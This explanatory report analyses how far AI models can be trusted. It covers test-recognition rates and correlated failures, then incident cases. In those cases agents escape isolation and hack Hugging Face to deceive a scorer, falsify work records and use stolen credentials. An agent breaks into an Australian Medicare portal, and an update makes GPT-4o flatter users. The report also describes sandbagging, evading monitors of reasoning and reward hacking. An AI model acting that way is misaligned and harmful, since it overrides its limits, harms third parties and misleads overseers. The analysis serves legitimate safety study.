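The rule of three assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, but a model that can recognise a test might behave well only in tests. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At maximum reasoning, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence that it was aligned or misaligned.

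If the assistant recognised 41 percent of trials as tests and a household ignored those, the household would need about 5,350 clean trials to be left with 3,150. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the assistant always writes down its suspicion. If the assistant recognised every trial without mentioning it, no number of trials would help.

A model can recognise a test without changing its conduct. OpenAI repeated the comparison on replayed coding tasks using only cases in which neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the improvement is not just a result of Astra behaving better when it recognises a test. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies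 in them. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that nothing is real, its 29.2 percent result is little evidence of how it would treat real software. However, AISI points out that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before they acted outside their scope.

Evaluators depend on the model's written reasoning to sort out these possibilities, and that reasoning has become less informative. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test, it could do so undetected. Astra has fewer visible faults and its reasoning is harder to monitor, which is close to the combination METR had said would worry it. But Astra could also be a model that has simply improved, since OpenAI saw most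 of the evasion when it told the model to evade.

### Copies that share a fault

Copies of the same AI assistant installed in 10,000 households all have the same dispositions, whereas 10,000 human bookkeepers would differ from one another. This makes testing the assistant more worthwhile, because 3,150 clean trials with one copy are evidence about all of them, and no family could run that many by itself.

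It also changes how harm arrives. Suppose that each assistant has a 0.01 percent chance of emptying an account on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one household loses its savings each day, and an insurer can plan for that. If instead all the copies share a fault that a particular event sets off, such as a new format for bank statements, then nothing happens on most days, and on one day in 10,000 every household loses its savings at once. The average number of losses is the same. For N households and a daily harm rate h, however, the variance of that number is

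Nh(1 − h)

when the failures are independent and

N²h(1 − h)

when they all occur together, which is 10,000 times larger here.

Tests can easily miss a fault of this kind. If evaluators run 3,150 trials but use only 100 different bills, they may never see a problem with an unusual bill, and they have evidence closer to that of 100 independent trials than 3,150. Published results need similar caution. In Apollo's research task, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would do. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below 0.015 percent, but only for that task and those instructions.

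An employer who catches one bookkeeper stealing learns little about other bookkeepers, but if one household discovers its AI assistant sending money to a stranger, every other household with the same version should check its account. The developer can repair all the copies with one update.

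## Incident reports: capable AI systems that caused harm

Outside simulated tests, several AI systems caused trouble for people and organisations in 2025 and 2026. In some cases, investigators could read what the systems had written while working. These records help establish whether the failure lay in the system's ability, its harm avoidance, or the competence of the people running it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

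In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a *flag*, using only that flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off its product safeguards to measure the models' full skill. It ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

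The agents got onto the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used Hugging Face users' login details that were exposed online, took over a computing environment rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

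*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had set up an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

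Many of these agents had failed at their assigned tasks, but this is weak evidence about their ability, because some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents were certainly able to attack a well-defended company. The attack was a failure of harm avoidance, since Hugging Face had no part in the test.

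### What the agents were after

OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly hoping that data stored at Hugging Face would reveal how an automated scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

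Hundreds of the agents attacked a company to get around a check on how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

Which of the two accounts is right affects what to expect of such agents elsewhere. An agent that only wants an answer has no reason to misbehave once it has one, but an agent that wants its work to look honest also has a reason to falsify the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false records of what the agent had done. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But some agents also gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious material they submitted to Hugging Face.

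The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted the same limit and carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

A few agents showed some restraint. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third probably took part in the break-in itself, but vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this an improper way to influence a real person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

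The agents were more considerate towards each other. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and a few described this in their reasoning as altruistic. The dishonest manager described by Mayer and colleagues shows similar benevolence towards a favourite employee. OpenAI's less flattering explanation is that it had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and they extended the habit to channels nobody had approved. On either explanation, the agents' cooperation made them more dangerous to everyone else.

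All these findings on motive are tentative. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although it was one of the two models under investigation. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they warn that their account may be too charitable. Each of their searches for signs that the agents knew they were doing something unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

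Hugging Face's own investigators saw no hostility either. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This may be true, but a lack of hostility was not enough, because the company needed the agents to respect the limits of what it had permitted.

### What OpenAI had missed

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Its agents began leaving each other messages in May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service. It took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and restarted the tests on 7 July. It first noticed suspicious activity from the new attack on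 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to set a particular time on a social-media post, but its screen had no control for this. The agent took over the machine it was running on, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

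OpenAI says it is now isolating its test systems more strictly, monitoring agents' written reasoning, changing its training, and putting one team structure in charge of incidents. Isolation limits what a badly behaved agent can reach, and monitoring helps people notice bad behavior, but only the changes to training are meant to make agents behave better.

### The Medicare portal and the late email

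Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website, and nobody had noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

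The immediate harm seems to have been small. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the agent copied unpublished health statistics and internal files, but the statistics were totals that did not identify anyone. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. The agent was good at finding data, and it kept going after a refusal. Few people would call a human researcher incompetent for doing this.

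OpenAI's own conduct did more damage to trust. The table shows how long the news took to travel.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
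| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach becomes public | 97 |

Weak detection can explain the first 54 days. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, and a company that is hiding something does not usually go looking for it. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. It eventually wrote to an address that outside researchers use to report weaknesses, although the intruder was OpenAI's own agent. The government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

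Manzini and colleagues set separate conditions for a developer's competence and its alignment, and the evidence does not settle which one OpenAI failed. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to "problems with protocols", which would be a failure of competence. But a company that wanted to avoid attention might also have sent a quiet email to a public inbox, and that would be a failure of alignment. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news story, adds that Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the government received the email. If that is right, OpenAI could easily have raised the matter sooner, though Altman may not have known about it.

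OpenAI apologised in September and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company should have done better. He said it now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. Either better procedures or fear of another scandal could explain the faster warning, so, as with Potter's employer, it does not prove that the company's motives have improved.

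In November the Australian government, which did not want to depend on OpenAI's motives, accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. One is compulsory reporting of incidents within fixed time limits. Another would create a criminal offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. A court could apply this without deciding whether an AI agent has intentions, because it would be judging what the company did. The plans still need legislation, and Infobae notes that the announcement did not define when a model counts as out of control.

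### Ten runs out of 122

Neither of these cases shows how often agents behave like this. AISI, which later ran the simulated supply chain attacks, has published one incident with a usable count. It found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs in July 2026.

The share of runs with at least one such action is

10 / 122 ≈ 8.2 percent,

with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 14.4 percent. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give a misleading figure of almost 16 percent, because an agent that had gone outside its task once often did so again. The interval also assumes that the runs were independent, so it is too narrow if many of them used the same model on the same task.

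These actions were unauthorised but not necessarily harmful. An agent could look up a public page against instructions without affecting anyone, or it could interfere with somebody's website. The figure also comes from difficult security tests, where agents have a reason to look for another way in. An agent that books holidays might take unauthorised actions far less often.

AISI says some models have mistaken real environments for simulations. If an agent in any of these ten runs made that mistake about the live internet, its failure was partly one of ability, because an agent that would never attack a real website can still attack one it wrongly believes is fake. The operator can reduce this risk by cutting off internet access, which helps even if the agent misjudges its situation.

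### A chatbot that agreed too much

The Medicare agent's conduct looked bad as soon as anyone saw it, but many users at first saw nothing wrong with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The model was meant to answer users' questions and help with whatever they brought to it. After the update, it flattered them and endorsed doubtful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the new version within days.

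OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and that this had probably weakened the safeguards against flattery. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery, and it released the new version.

The people at risk were the users and anyone affected by what they did next. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could reinforce anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Users felt supported when the model agreed with them, as in the experiments on sycophancy. OpenAI did not establish how many people were harmed, and a user who had quarrelled with a relative after bad advice might never have blamed the chatbot.

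Flattery undermines the last step of Mayer and colleagues' model, in which bad results lower a trustor's opinion of a trustee. A household trusts its assistant less after a missed rent payment, but a flattered user mistakes a harmful answer for a good one and trusts the next answer more. The developer had the same problem because its training treated users' approval as evidence of quality, so more ratings of the same kind would only have made the model more agreeable.

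### Inability, bad intent and the wrong aim

When someone violates our trust, we usually want to know whether they were unable or unwilling to do better. The Hugging Face agents don't clearly fit either description. They had the skill to stay within their task, some of their written reasoning stated the task's limits, and a few refused to cross them. In a person, this would be good evidence of dishonesty. But nothing in the transcripts suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it.

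The closest human comparison is probably a salesman who invents orders to meet his target. He bears his customers no grudge and may be excellent at selling, but he lacks integrity because he pursues the target by means his employer would reject. The agents lack integrity in the same sense, whether or not they have feelings, because the 1995 model requires only that a trustee keep to principles the trustor accepts. The salesman's employer can change his behaviour by changing his bonus or the threat of dismissal, whereas agents pursue whatever their training has reinforced, so the developer has to change that.

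One way to separate inability from a wrong aim is to ask whether more skill would have reduced the harm. A more skilled Medicare agent would still have entered the portal, and might have left fewer traces. A more persuasive version of the flattering GPT-4o would have misled more people. Greater ability makes things worse in both cases, so the fault lies in the system's aim. The case is different when an agent attacks a real website that it mistakes for a simulation, because better judgement would prevent the attack.

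In the Hugging Face case, more perceptive agents might have avoided the attack, but they would still have cheated. If they had realised that nobody was checking their methods, they would have submitted the flags and left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have recorded a false result. The agents' poor understanding of the test led to the attack, but they would not have needed to fool the scorer if they had been willing to report that the task was impossible.

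The answer also depends on whether one is judging the machine or its developer. OpenAI did not want agents that break into companies or a chatbot that flatters people, but its training produced both. So the same event can be a failure of harm avoidance in the machine and a failure of ability in its developer. The company's apology may help if Australians blame faulty procedures for the late disclosure of the Medicare breach, but research on apologies between people suggests it would help less if they suspected concealment.

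### Whether the fault lay in the test

Some readers of these reports will conclude that the systems behaved roughly as one should expect, and that the people who set up the tests were at fault. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, then gave hacking agents impossible tasks, a lot of computing time and a shared service through which they could reach each other. In its report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that depended on a rare combination of circumstances. In later experiments, agents with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products were over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

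This is good evidence that conditions matter, but it does not show that the agents' dispositions were harmless, because different agents behaved differently in the same conditions and the test instructions had ruled out every method but one. The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards, but its task was to research public spending, and nothing in that task implied that breaking into websites was part of the exercise. The GPT-4o update reached ordinary users in a finished product, so a test set-up cannot explain its behaviour.

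Even a hundredfold reduction may be too small for a product in wide use. If agents without the product's safeguards broke into something once in 1,000 tasks, there would still be 10 break-ins per million tasks with them. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and ran them on ExploitGym, so the reduction could be larger or smaller for household chores or office work.

The two explanations also suggest different precautions. If the test set-up was at fault, the developer should disconnect the internet and remove impossible tasks. But if the agents' aims were at fault, they may behave similarly whenever a task is blocked, as many are in ordinary use.

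### How far the cases can be generalised

The public learns about AI incidents only when someone finds them and decides to publish. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching old records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. According to testimony reported by Infobae, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the attack on Hugging Face and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That may mean that its agents behaved better, that they had fewer opportunities to misbehave, or that the search missed something. A published incident is therefore evidence against a developer's product, but also slight evidence that the developer is open.

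The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. These cases show that the Hugging Face agents were not unique, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in the same period or how many incidents went unreported.

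Even a well-documented incident can yield very different rates. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests but withheld the exact number. If there were 20,000, 3.5 percent of them attacked Hugging Face. Among agents already active on the message board, over 90 percent did. A developer can use the first figure to estimate how often a test will go wrong, while the second suggests how agents behave once many others around them are misbehaving.

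Causes are harder still to establish. OpenAI found that misconduct increased during training, which fits its view that rewards for cheating were responsible, but other things also changed over the same period. To test the explanation, researchers would have to train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same tasks. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to study how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or what worse things the agents might have done. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential information from their report, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

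They also could not question the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the model would do the same thing again. METR has since asked developers to let independent investigators run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data.
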